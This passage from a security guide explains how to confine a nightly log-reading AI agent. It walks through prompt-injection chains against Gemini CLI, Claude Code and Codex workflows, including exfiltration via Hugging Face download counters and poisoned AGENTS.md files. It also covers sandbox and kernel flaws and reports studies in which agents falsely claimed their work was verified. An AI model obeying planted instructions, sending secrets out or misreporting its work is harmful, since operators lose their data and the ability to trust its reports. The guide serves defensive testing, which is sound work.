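4. The attacker uses the token to start another workflow, which has permission to change the project, and points it at code of their own.
5. That code steals the second workflow's token, and the attacker can now change the source code of Gemini CLI itself.

Lisichkin ran the full chain on copies of the workflows, with a system prompt relaxed so that the model would comply. This test therefore shows what a successful injection leads to, but gives little evidence of how often injections succeed. An injection also worked on a live workflow in another Google project, where the agent copied its parent process's environment, including an API key, into the public issue. Google disabled the workflow in several projects the day after the report.

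The fix didn't fully work in Google's own pipeline. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026), by the same researcher, describes a test of a later version, 0.46.0, in which the agent ran Python although the workflow permitted only `echo` and a file-reading tool. The workflow set its allowlist under the name `coreTools`, but this version recognized only `tools.core`. Gemini CLI ignored the unrecognized name without reporting an error, and `--yolo` then allowed everything.

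The agent could therefore send out a credential file for Google Cloud. The account behind it could impersonate every other service account in the same cloud project, including one with broad editing rights. A setup script that Google offered to all users of its GitHub Action for Gemini CLI had given the account that power, so other organisations may have had the same weakness. Google introduced fixes within six days of the report in June 2026 and said the cloud project was a sandbox used only for labelling issues.

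Before noticing the broken allowlist, Lisichkin had tried to steal the credential using only the two permitted tools, by having the model read the file and repeat it through `echo`. The model lost track after about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long. A working allowlist doesn't rule out theft, but it would have made this attack much harder.

Other companies besides Google used this design. In *PromptPwnd*, a report by the security company Aikido, Daelman counts at least five Fortune 500 companies whose pipelines similarly expose an agent to text from outsiders.

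### Three rounds of fixes in Claude Code

Meged presented attacks on all three major vendors' agents at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own project with the default settings, so no vendor could blame a customer's configuration.

Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code approved certain Git commands in advance and ran 23 checks on them for dangerous shell syntax. Meged used a Git option whose value is the path of a program. The command contained none of the syntax covered by the checks, so Git ran the program. Trail of Bits and RyotaK had already found the same kind of argument injection in agents that people run interactively.

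Anthropic then removed general shell access from the action, but Claude Code still approved more than 40 read-only commands automatically. It restricted a shorter list of these commands to files in the project's directory. That list included `cat` but not `tac`, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, so the agent could use `tac` to read the job's secrets outside it. Meged got the secrets from the action's public report of its results.

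After Anthropic closed that route, Meged could still make the agent read a secret but had no obvious way to get it out. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 websites without asking permission, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that publishes each model's download count. Meged created 64 repositories there, one for each character the secret might contain. He had the agent go through the secret and fetch the repository matching each character, so the download count that rose revealed the character.

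OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* covers only this last route, which Anthropic closed in version 2.1.163. The fetches had bypassed both the permission prompt and the user's list of allowed tools. Anthropic at first considered the file reading outside its threat model. That position would be easier to defend if the agent could not send data out, but Meged's use of the download counter shows how hard it is to be sure of that.

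Microsoft (2026) found that the same action could expose a pipeline's secrets while reading untrusted content. GMO Flatt Security found that one of the action's modes didn't check whether a human account had triggered it, although another mode did.

### Instructions that one run leaves for the next

Many agents read standing instructions from a file in the project, which Codex and several others call `AGENTS.md`. If an attacker can get one run to write instructions to that file, a later run will follow them as if they came from the operator.

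OpenAI had a workflow that ran Codex twice in the same directory to find duplicate issues. The first run read the issue and classified it. Ordinary code checked the classification, and then a second run, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. Meged got the first run to write an `AGENTS.md` file containing the attacker's instructions. The classification was valid and the code didn't check the directory for new files, so the second run loaded those instructions while holding the token.

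OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs, each with its own copy of the project. It also documented `AGENTS.md` as untrusted input, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*. Underhill adds that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack in which a malicious software library writes an `AGENTS.md` file while Codex is building a project. The file contains instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of the summary that a person reviews. By design, Codex treats these files as trusted. OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk, because a malicious library can already run code.

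That answer is fair if the library can already do everything the agent can. It's weaker if the agent's next run has credentials that the library's code never had, or if a reviewer trusts the agent's summary more than the library. It doesn't apply to the duplicate-issue workflow, where the attacker had only written an issue and couldn't run any code.

The nightly agent has the same problem if it keeps notes between runs. A log line it reads on Monday could lead it to write "the security team has approved deleting the old archive" in its notes. On Tuesday the log line may be gone, but the agent still reads the note, which looks like its own work.

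### Logs that outsiders can write

The shop's logs include text that visitors' software sends. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud services also log text from outsiders, such as file names and request parameters. An attacker can also put text into an error log by sending input that makes the application fail, since many applications include the input in the error message.

*LogJack* (2026) measured how agents respond to such text. Its benchmark contains 42 pieces of planted text in the kinds of logs that cloud services produce. Eight models from seven providers acted as debugging agents under three prompts. Each model had 160 trials per prompt, with five trials for each text, which is enough for only 32 texts, so the count evidently leaves out some of the 42. Depending on the model and prompt, the agents ran the planted command word for word in 0% to 86.2% of trials. The cloud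 providers' own filters missed most of the planted text.

The wide range means the choice of model matters a great deal. A score of 0% is encouraging, but zero successes in 160 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3%, by the method *LogJack* uses for its confidence intervals. The tests also used fixed texts, whereas a real attacker can revise theirs.

In another study, planted telemetry (the measurements and messages a system reports about itself) led operations agents to compromise the clusters of machines they managed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that a filter based on the telemetry's structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. The summary gives no rates, so the two studies can't be compared.

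One web request would be enough to start such an attack on the original nightly agent. The visitor could write the browser description to look like a maintenance notice with an instruction to remove a directory. Because the agent runs as root and is allowed to use `find`, the visitor might get it to run any command on the server.

The same text can do far less to the revised agent, but it can still falsify the summary. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies this kind of attack on models without tools, where the attacker wants the model to label an intrusion harmless or omit it from a report. Such an omission may become permanent, because the company's clean-up deletes compressed logs after 30 days.

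The company can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program extract the time, status code and error type from each line and give the model only those. The agent then can't report which address caused an error, but the program can add a line number so a person can look it up. Error types are safe to pass on only if the program picks them from a fixed list, since an error message may contain the visitor's text.

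### How small risks add up

Suppose each run has a 1% chance of going wrong and the runs are independent. The chance that a nightly job gets through a whole year without a failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 365 times, so the chance of at least one failure is

```
1 - 0.99^365 = 0.974
```

or about 97%. The table gives the same calculation for smaller risks and for an hourly job.

| Risk per run | At least one failure in a year, nightly | At least one failure in a year, hourly |
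|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 31% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 3.6% | 58% |

The risk per run has to be below about 1 in 36,000 to keep the yearly risk of the nightly job below 1%. In Anthropic's tests without a judge, injections succeeded 0.09% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tried once every night for a year would have a 28% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can write to a log can also make more than one attempt a night.

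The calculation is reasonable for unrelated accidents but not for attacks, which are hardly independent. Lisichkin reports that Google's model refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, then complied with a request that never mentioned secrets. Attackers can learn from each refusal. If the workflow is public, they can also practice on a copy until something works, without the owner seeing any failed attempts. An attacker with a text that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of success within three nights.

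Runs can also fail together, so a long clean record can be misleading. Suppose one log text in a hundred misleads the model every time and the rest never do. If the same text stays in the log all year, the chance of any failure is only 1%, but a failure would recur every night. A persistent instruction file can also link failures, because one bad run makes all the later ones more dangerous. The 97% figure, which treats each night's 1% risk as independent, is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real risk. An administrator gains more by limiting what a failed run can do than by estimating the rate precisely.

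### Setting up the nightly run

The gate should refuse anything it would otherwise refer to a person, and the harness should record the refusal and end the job with an error. The company also needs an alert if no summary arrives by morning, because some workflows may fail silently once their allowlist takes effect, according to Google's advisory. After each update, the administrator can have the scheduled job attempt a harmless command that isn't on the allowlist and confirm that the harness refuses it. This test would have revealed the renamed setting in Gemini CLI.

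Reading and clean-up should be separate jobs, as they already are if `shop`'s crontab runs the script. If the agent has to decide whether the clean-up runs, it should output a single word, such as `clean` or `skip`, and a small program should check that word before starting the script. The two jobs shouldn't share a writable directory, because the attack on OpenAI's workflow used a shared one to get past the workflow's check.

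Credentials should last for one run and permit only what that run needs. If the model provider issues only long-lived keys, the separate key-holding service described earlier can accept a random token created for each run and cancel it afterwards. Lisichkin's attack kept the job running while the token was in use, so the job needs a time limit too.

The service from the previous section needs four more settings under `[Service]`:

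```
RuntimeDirectory=logagent
WorkingDirectory=/etc/logagent
Environment=HOME=/run/logagent
TimeoutStartSec=30min
```

A timer that starts this service at 2 a.m. won't start a second copy while the first is running, and systemd stops the job after 30 minutes. Without that limit, one stuck run could block every later run. Under cron, putting `flock -n /var/lib/logagent/run.lock` in front of the agent's command keeps a new run from starting while another holds the lock.

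The other settings deal with files that a later run would trust. Root owns `/etc/logagent`, which contains the standing instructions and the harness's settings, so the agent can read them but not change them. The agent's home directory is `/run/logagent`, which systemd creates empty for each run and deletes afterwards, along with any notes, saved approvals or shell startup files. A harness that stores its login there will need to get it another way. Notes can still carry over between runs if a person reviews them and copies them into `/etc/logagent`. The administrator should also bar `logagent` from using cron, since a misled agent could otherwise schedule a job.

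OpenAI runs its own persistent agents with a sandbox, automatic review, a separate agent identity and monitoring. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, goes further and advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on. It also objects to using such an agent's output for security decisions. The revised nightly agent can't run arbitrary code, but it still runs on the server. The company could follow more of this advice by copying the filtered logs to another machine and running the agent there, and by using a conventional monitoring program, rather than the agent's summary, to detect break-ins.

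## Confining the command with a sandbox

If the gate lets a harmful command through, only the account's permissions limit the damage, and `logagent` can still read every file that the server leaves open to all users. A sandbox adds tighter restrictions on a process and everything it starts. The kernel enforces them on each system call, after the shell has interpreted the command text, so disguising the command doesn't get around them.

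### What each layer restricts

Linux namespaces give a group of processes their own view of part of the system. Bubblewrap, a small program that Claude Code uses on Linux, starts with an empty view of the file system and adds only the host directories its caller lists, each either read-only or writable. If the list leaves out `/home`, a command inside can't open anything there. The listed directories are the host's own, so anything a command changes in a writable one also changes on the host.

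Landlock, another Linux feature, leaves the whole file system visible but limits what a process may do with it. Even an unprivileged process can use it to give up rights for itself and its children, for instance by keeping write access to only one project directory. Each rule refers to a directory that the process has already opened, so nobody can redirect the rule by swapping the path later.

Seccomp filters system calls by their number and numeric arguments. It can block `mount` altogether, but it can't restrict `open` to a single directory because it can't read the text of a path. It works best for closing off parts of the kernel that a job never uses.

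On macOS, Claude Code and several other agents use Apple's Seatbelt, which applies a profile of rules about files, network connections and other operations.

Containers combine several Linux isolation features. Docker gives a process its own files, process list and network, removes many of root's capabilities and adds a seccomp filter. A virtual machine goes further by running a separate kernel on simulated hardware.

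| Layer | What it restricts | What the command still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Which files the command can find, and optionally its network | The kernel and every directory on the list |
| Landlock | Reading, writing and running files, and some network connections | The kernel, and details such as a file's size and owner |
| Seccomp | Which system calls the command can make | All files, and the rest of the kernel |
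| Seatbelt | Whatever the profile denies | The macOS kernel and whatever the profile allows |
| Container | Files, processes, network and root's capabilities | The kernel, and any mounted directory or socket |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside the simulated hardware | The physical machine, the software that simulates the hardware, and shared folders |

A sandboxed process can get around a restricted view of the file system by using a file descriptor opened outside the sandbox, because using the descriptor doesn't require looking up a path. Rashidi cites Leaky Vessels, a 2024 flaw of this kind in runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers. The flaw left a descriptor for a host directory open, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's files.

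### Root inside a container

By default, root inside a Docker container has the same user ID, 0, as root on the host. It can install packages and rewrite the container's own `/etc`. It can't load kernel modules or mount file systems, because Docker withholds the necessary capabilities, and it can't see most of the host's files. The `--privileged` option restores those capabilities. If the host shares a directory with the container, the container's root can normally change files there that belong to the host's root.

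A user namespace prevents this by translating user IDs. Podman, an alternative to Docker, can run in a rootless mode that maps the container's root to the ordinary account that started it. A root process then has root's powers over the container, but the kernel treats it as that ordinary account when it opens a host file. To check a container, an administrator can run `cat /proc/self/uid_map` inside it. A line that reads `0 0 4294967295` means user IDs are not being translated.

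### Mounted sockets and host directories

Docker's background service takes requests through a socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`. If someone mounts that socket in a container, a command inside can start a second container to get root access to the host, just as a member of the `docker` group can.

An unofficial copy of the documentation for Clawdbot (OpenClaw's original name) includes an example that mounts this socket into the agent's sandbox. It recommends making such mounts read-only unless write access is essential. That achieves almost nothing for a socket, because it stops the container from deleting or replacing the socket file but not from connecting and sending requests. According to later documentation, OpenClaw blocks mounts of the socket, `/etc`, `/proc` and several similar directories.

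According to OpenClaw, the OpenClaw process on the host still uses the Docker socket to run its sandboxes. An attacker who takes over that process therefore gains root privileges, unless Docker runs in rootless mode.

Mounting an ordinary host directory can also defeat the sandbox if a program outside it relies on the directory's contents. A command that can write to a mounted home directory could add a line to the shell's startup file, and that line would run outside the sandbox at the next login.

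Sandboxing mistakes are common. Suwansathit and colleagues assigned 39 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories to the container boundary, 16 of them rated high or critical, and found that the strength of the isolation depended entirely on how the operator had configured the container software. In SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark included in Rashidi's survey, capable models could locate and exploit misconfigurations and kernel flaws planted in containers. The models were given escape as their task, so the benchmark measures what they can do and not how often an agent would try to escape.

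### The four OpenClaw flaws

OpenClaw can use NVIDIA's OpenShell for sandboxing through an optional plugin. In the plugin's default mode, the host keeps the main copy of the project. OpenClaw uploads that copy to the sandbox before each command and downloads the changes afterwards. Its file tools work from outside the sandbox.

Cyera, a data security company, reported four flaws in OpenClaw on 22 April 2026, two of them in this plugin. *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* describes both as race conditions between checking a path and using it. With a well-timed symbolic link, an attacker could make OpenClaw overwrite a host file outside the shared project directory (CVE-2026-44112) or return the contents of such a file (CVE-2026-44113).

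OpenClaw had fixed the same kind of read race in another file tool three weeks earlier, according to Averlon's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg*. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each place in its code, which may be why the earlier fix didn't cover the plugin.

CVE-2026-44115 was a fault in how OpenClaw's command gate handled heredocs, which are blocks of text inside a command that the shell passes to a program as input. The shell replaces any variables in a heredoc with their values unless the marker that introduces it is quoted. The gate didn't check for this, so it could approve a harmless-looking command that printed an access key from the environment. The gate now rejects such expansions but still allows heredocs with a quoted marker, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026).

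The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-44118, was in a service that lets programs on the host use OpenClaw's tools. The service listens only on the loopback interface, which other machines can't reach. It checked each caller's token correctly, but it relied on a header written by the caller to decide whether the caller was the owner. Any program with a valid token could claim to be the owner and change OpenClaw's settings or schedule jobs. OpenClaw now issues separate tokens to owners and others and ignores the header, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw*.

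### How the flaws combine

The attack in Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) starts with code running inside the sandbox, perhaps through prompt injection or a malicious plugin. The attacker then steals credentials with the read race, takes control of OpenClaw with the ownership flaw and leaves a back door with the write race. These three flaws don't depend on one another, so the attacker can use them in any order. If the operator uses an allowlist, the attacker can also steal keys with the heredoc flaw.

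The ownership step may be harder than this outline suggests. Cyera says the attacker needs a valid token and access to the host's loopback interface. A sandbox with its own network has a separate loopback interface, so code inside it might first have to use the write race to run a program on the host.

Severity estimates for the write race differ widely. Cyera rates it 9.6 out of 10, while GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) gives 5.3 under version 3 of CVSS. VulnCheck, which assigned the official score, first gave it 6.0 under version 4, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-44112 Detail* (2026). In that score, VulnCheck treated the attack as difficult and counted no damage outside the vulnerable component. By July it had reversed both judgements and raised the score to 8.4, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026). The later score is more convincing, because a sandbox escape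 causes damage outside the sandbox and attackers have reliably won races like this since 2005.

OpenClaw's developers fixed all four flaws within about a day, in version 2026.4.22. That version may not be enough, because OffSeq's *GHSA-rj6p-xmxr-qj4h* lists another fault in the same loopback service and recommends version 2026.4.24 or later. The fault let non-owner callers bypass a restriction on owner-only tools.

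In May 2026, Cyera also counted the OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach. It found about 65,000 with Shodan and about 180,000 with ZoomEye, two search engines that scan for such servers. Adding the figures would count many servers twice, and ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* presents them as a range. The number has grown since the end of January, when Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found about 21,000.

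Neither count measures how many servers were vulnerable. The scans don't separate patched versions from unpatched ones, and the two race conditions affect only operators who installed the OpenShell plugin. OpenClaw's sandboxing is off by default, and an attacker who can run commands on a server with that setting has no sandbox to escape. A server that the scans missed can still be attacked through a web page that the agent reads.

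### Approval must not relax confinement

A gate and a sandbox protect a machine better together only if one still works when the other fails. Codex CLI lost that benefit when its allow rules switched off the sandbox. OpenClaw has a similar feature by design, and its *Sandbox vs Tool Policy vs Elevated* describes "elevated" mode as an escape hatch that runs commands outside the sandbox. The first design rule is therefore that approving a command must never relax its confinement.

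The heredoc flaw is a good test of this rule, because the gate approved a command it should have stopped. If that command runs in a sandbox that holds no keys, the shell has nothing valuable to insert. Docker runs OpenClaw this way in its own sandboxes, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the keys to outgoing requests. The rule gives little protection if the operator puts the keys inside the sandbox.

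An agent may need to run an approved command that the sandbox would block, such as one that downloads a library or writes to a second directory. The person approving the command can grant access to that one website or directory and leave the rest of the sandbox in place. A task that needs much more access, such as changing the host's network settings, belongs in a separate tool that does only that task.

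### Files and claims from inside the sandbox

Any tool that runs outside the sandbox should treat files and paths from inside it as hostile. Claude Code's unsandboxed editor and OpenClaw's file tools did not, and in each case a confined process could use the tool's wider permissions.

OpenClaw fixed its file reads using the method recommended earlier for avoiding races. According to *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), it now opens the file without following links, where the system supports this, and then checks the descriptor. For writes, the corresponding advisory describes path checks followed by write functions restricted to the shared directory. The path checks alone wouldn't stop a swap made between the check and the write, so the protection depends on those functions keeping an open handle to the directory.

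A file can be dangerous even in a permitted location. Git runs programs called hooks from a project's `.git` directory, so a hook written inside the sandbox could run outside it when the programmer next commits a change. OpenClaw's *OpenShell* says that the plugin never copies `.git`, symbolic links or sockets between the sandbox and the host, and leaves out hook directories at the top of the project. The drawback is that a repository the agent creates in the sandbox loses its Git history before the next command.

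Code can still leave the sandbox in other files. Based on that description, the plugin would copy back a changed build script or the `.vscode/tasks.json` file from the Kiro flaw. The rule therefore applies to people too, because a programmer who builds the project on the host after the agent has worked on it is running files from the sandbox.

The ownership flaw involved no file or path, so the rule as stated would have missed it. The rule needs to cover everything a confined process can send, including headers and environment variables. A service outside the sandbox should identify a caller by something the caller can't change, as OpenClaw now does with its tokens.

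### Copy Fail and the shared kernel

Both rules assume that the kernel enforces the sandbox correctly. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux flaw that the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026, broke that assumption for most sandboxes that share the host's kernel.

Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and processes that read the same file share the cached copy. The Copy Fail vulnerability let an ordinary user write four chosen bytes at a time into the cached copy of any file they could read. The write went through the kernel's encryption interface, so it avoided the usual permission check. An attacker could alter the cached copy of `su`, a set-user-ID program for switching accounts, without changing the file on disk, and get root's rights when `su` next ran. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' page, says that the attack did not depend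 on a race condition and that one script worked on every Linux distribution shipped since 2017.

A read-only mount did not protect against the flaw. Sandboxes built with bubblewrap often include the host's own `/usr`, so a confined command and an administrator outside the sandbox would use the same cached copy of `su`. Containers usually have their own programs, but those built from the same image can share cached files, and one may have more privileges than the others. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) traces how the flaw leads from a container to root on the host under Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines.

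Rootless containers did better in one test. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes running the published attack in rootless Podman, where the kernel denied it root privileges on the host. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *CVE-2026-31431* objected that the forbidden write had still succeeded. The commenter argued that the attack had no useful effect only because its process was already root inside the container, and that a different attack could use the same write. The objection is sound, so the test shows that user namespaces stopped this attack but doesn't show that they contained the flaw.

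A seccomp filter could block the flaw completely, because programs can reach the encryption interface only through an `AF_ALG` socket, which few of them need. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, recommended such a filter as an immediate measure. The company listed sandboxes for AI-generated code among the systems at highest risk and advised moving them to small virtual machines or to gVisor, which handles a program's system calls in a separate process so that few reach the host's kernel directly.

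In a virtual machine, the attack can alter only the page cache of that machine's own kernel. The attacker may become root inside the virtual machine but still has to escape it. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, claims that E2B's agent sandboxes, which are small virtual machines, were unaffected by design. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with how the flaw works.

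Kernel updates have since fixed Copy Fail. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) advised updating shared servers and container hosts first, and it makes sense to give machines that run agents the same priority. The flaw existed for almost nine years before anyone published it, so an up-to-date kernel may well contain another unpublished flaw.

### What the nightly agent's sandbox can cover

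The company can confine most of the nightly agent's work. The agent needs access to one directory and its model provider to read the logs and write a summary, and it doesn't need to change anything on the server. The clean-up is different because its purpose is to delete files.

| Option for the nightly agent | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| systemd's restrictions on the existing service | Nothing new to install | Shares the kernel and the host's programs |
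| Bubblewrap or Landlock | Also works for an agent started from a terminal | The harness or a script has to apply it every time |
| Rootless container with the logs mounted read-only | Its own set of programs | Shares the kernel; someone has to update the image |
| Container running as root with `/var/log` writable | The agent can do the whole job | A mistake can destroy any log on the server |
| Virtual machine with copies of the logs | Its own kernel | Someone has to copy the logs, and the clean-up has to run elsewhere |

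systemd's restrictions are probably enough here. The gate allows this agent three narrow commands, so an attacker would have to get past the gate before attacking the kernel. An agent that builds and tests strangers' code runs hostile programs as part of its job, and a virtual machine is worth the trouble for that.

The company can add these lines to the service from the previous sections:

```
NoNewPrivileges=yes
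ProtectSystem=strict
ProtectHome=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=
RestrictAddressFamilies=AF_UNIX AF_INET AF_INET6
SystemCallArchitectures=native
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=localhost
```

`ProtectSystem=strict` makes almost the whole file system read-only, apart from the service's own temporary and runtime directories. `RestrictAddressFamilies` uses a seccomp filter to allow only three types of socket, which would have blocked Copy Fail. The last two lines let the agent connect only to services on the same server. It can reach its model provider through the separate service that holds the key, but it can't send the logs directly to an outside server. It can still reach other local services, including any DNS resolver that forwards lookups to the internet. OpenShell's default policy is stricter because, according to NVIDIA, it denies all outbound traffic that the operator hasn't allowed.

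With `NoNewPrivileges`, `sudo` no longer works, so the agent can't start the clean-up itself. Instead, the small program that checks the agent's `clean` or `skip` can start a second service from outside the sandbox:

```
[Service]
Type=oneshot
User=shop
NoNewPrivileges=yes
ProtectSystem=strict
ReadWritePaths=/var/log/shop
PrivateNetwork=yes
ExecStart=/usr/local/sbin/tidy-shop-logs
```

This service can change the shop's logs and almost nothing else, but a sandbox can't distinguish an obsolete log from one that records a break-in. The company needs to be able to undo the changes the job has to make, for example by taking a file-system snapshot before each clean-up. Rashidi describes a research sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible units and reports that every rollback succeeded, though only in its developers' own tests.

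Some system files also give whoever can write to them more power than their location suggests. Suppose the company wants the agent to change how long the server keeps logs by editing a file in `/etc/logrotate.d`. The program that reads this file, `logrotate`, usually runs as root and can execute shell commands written in it. Even a sandbox that lets the agent write only that file gives it a way to become root. It would be safer for the agent to propose a number of days and for a program outside the sandbox to check that the number is, for example, between 14 and 90, and then write the file.

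## Testing the finished setup

The company now has one service that reads the logs, another that deletes old ones, and a small program between them that accepts only `clean` or `skip`. A broken control can go unnoticed for months, because on an ordinary night the system behaves the same with or without it. The administrator therefore has to test the controls by attempting the actions they should prevent.

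### A disposable machine with marker files

The tests should run on a disposable machine, such as a virtual machine that the administrator restores from a snapshot before each test. It should have the same harness version and service files as the real server, but with invented logs and worthless credentials. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested four coding agents, three of them against planted temptations. Dhuri accidentally left keys for four companies' services in every agent's environment, and one agent listed its environment and printed all four keys.

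Marker files are harmless stand-ins for real targets. They change, disappear or turn up elsewhere if a control fails. Each should contain a unique random string that the administrator can search for in the agent's summary and in its requests to the model.

For each control, the administrator tries one action that must succeed, one that the control must block, and one that would produce the blocked result in a different way.

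| Control | Must succeed | Must fail | Indirect attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | `logagent` reads `monday.log` | `logagent` deletes it | `logagent` deletes it through `sudo` |
| Command gate | `ls -l /var/log/shop` | `touch /run/logagent/marker` | The permitted `ls`, with its output redirected to that file |
| `read_log` | Reading `monday.log` | Reading a marker by its full path | Reading `friday.log`, a link to the marker |
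| Network limits | Reaching the service that holds the key | Connecting to an outside test server | Looking up a name whose DNS server the tester runs |
| Clean-up | `clean` deletes an expired log | `clean /srv/marker` deletes a marker | A log directory turns into a link to `/srv/marker` during the job |

The DNS lookup will probably get through if the server runs a local resolver, because the sandbox doesn't block that route.

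Only the control under test should be able to stop the forbidden action. The gate's marker belongs in `/run/logagent` because `logagent` can write there. If it were in `/etc`, file permissions would stop the write even if the gate were broken. In Dhuri's study, an error in the run script put a blocking filter in front of every run for three of the four temptations, with or without a file of written rules, so Dhuri couldn't tell whether the rules changed what the agents did there. For the clean-up test, the markers have to be old `.gz` files that `shop` may delete, and the administrator has to make `/srv/marker` writable in the service's sandbox. Once each control has passed alone, the administrator needs to run a test with all of them switched on.

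Most of these tests should use a script in place of the model to propose commands, since a real model may never attempt the forbidden action. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) used a fixed set of 16 calls in this way. A confirmation gate ran every call the user confirmed and blocked every call the user declined, but it stopped only half of the invalid calls because its protection depended on the user's answers. To test the sandbox without the gate or the model, the administrator can copy the service file and make the copy's `ExecStart` line run a test script.

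Testers should also run each indirect attempt once against a deliberately weakened setup, where it ought to succeed. If it fails there too, the test can't detect the fault. CodeAnt's comparison runs for the Claude Code race served a similar purpose.

### Judging by effects

Agents' reports are poor evidence of what happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) found that relying on the agent's word that a task was complete produced 21 false completions in 56 trials, while checking the actual state at the time of the report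 produced one.

An agent can also check its work and still be wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Eleven of 17 agents reported success, each after a test write that happened to work before the fault returned. The administrator should therefore check the machine after the run ends, not just when the agent reports.

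Like ParseGap, the test should record which processes start and which files change. On a Linux machine with the audit service installed, root can do both:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -S execveat -k agent

snapshot() {
  find /etc /srv/marker /var/log/shop -printf '%p %y %m %u %l\n' | sort
  find /etc /srv/marker /var/log/shop -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort
}
snapshot > /root/before
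# run one test here
snapshot > /root/after
diff /root/before /root/after
ausearch -k agent -i
```

The first line makes the kernel record every attempt to start a program, with its arguments. The `snapshot` function lists each file's type, permissions, owner, link target and content hash. It would miss a script in the agent's private `/tmp`, which no longer exists when the function runs, but the audit log would still show that the script ran.

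Testers have to start recording processes before they start the harness. Li found that Codex CLI ran Git at startup, before the model's first turn, and that Git, running outside the sandbox, executed a command configured in the untrusted repository. Li also compared the processes in 23 traced runs with the log of tool calls and could account for every process. When Li tested the comparison by repeating it with an empty log, it raised an alarm.

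The agent must not be able to alter any record used for the verdict. Root owns the audit log and snapshots, which protects them from an agent running as `logagent`. An agent running as root could rewrite them, so the machine should send its audit records to another computer as it creates them, and the administrator should compare the disk from outside the virtual machine. If the harness and the agent's commands share an account, the agent could also alter the harness's log. The outside test server keeps its own record of any request that reaches it.

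### Cases to include

The following cases cover the main faults from earlier sections.

| Case | Harmless setup | Evidence of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| File name that looks like an option | An empty file called `-rf` beside a directory that holds a marker | The directory is gone, and the audit log lists `-rf` as an argument of `rm` |
| Link in the workspace | `friday.log` links to a marker | The marker's string appears in the summary or in a request to the model |
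| Link in `/tmp` | A second account links a name the agent has used before to a marker | The marker's content has changed |
| Parent directory replaced | A log directory and a link to `/srv/marker` keep trading places during the job | A marker is missing |
| Missing variable | Each variable unset, then empty, with a file `/marker.gz` in the root directory | `/marker.gz` is gone |
| Overlapping runs | The scripted model waits while the tester starts a second run | The audit log shows two harnesses at work at once |
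| Hostile text in a log | A web request whose browser description asks the agent to contact the test server | The server has logged a request, or the summary omits a planted error |

The `/tmp` test needs two versions, one with the link directly in `/tmp` and one with it in a subdirectory that the second account created, because the kernel's link protection covers only the first. In both, the agent's account needs write permission on the marker.

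The file name tests also need a case where deletion should succeed. An expired log called `-old.log.gz` is a legitimate file, so the clean-up should delete it.

The hostile-text test needs the real model and many different texts, because its outcome depends on how the model responds.

### Work that the controls wrongly block

A gate that refuses every command would pass every test that uses only forbidden commands. The administrator should therefore also test the agent on ordinary summary jobs, including a quiet night, a night with thousands of errors, an empty log directory and a log with a space in its name. For each job, the administrator should record how many commands the gate refused and whether the agent produced a correct summary.

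In Li's ten-model benchmark, ShellPlan held back at least one command in 54 runs of harmless tasks, but the agents still completed 36 of the tasks, mostly by rewriting the command. Counting only the held-back commands would therefore overstate how often ShellPlan prevents harmless work. A rewritten command may also work around the restriction, so the administrator should check what it did.

A restriction can make an agent's work worse without blocking any of its actions. When Dhuri added a page of written rules to the test projects, Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, mainly because it followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that all tests passed, which was true of its own tests, but it failed more than half of the hidden ones. A checker that the agent can't see would catch these failures.

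### ShellPlan's race test

Li tested whether another process could make ShellPlan write outside the project. In each of 1,000 rounds, ShellPlan wrote a file into a directory while the other process kept replacing that directory with a link that led out of the project, but no write landed outside it.

| Outcome | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Unhandled exception | 741 |
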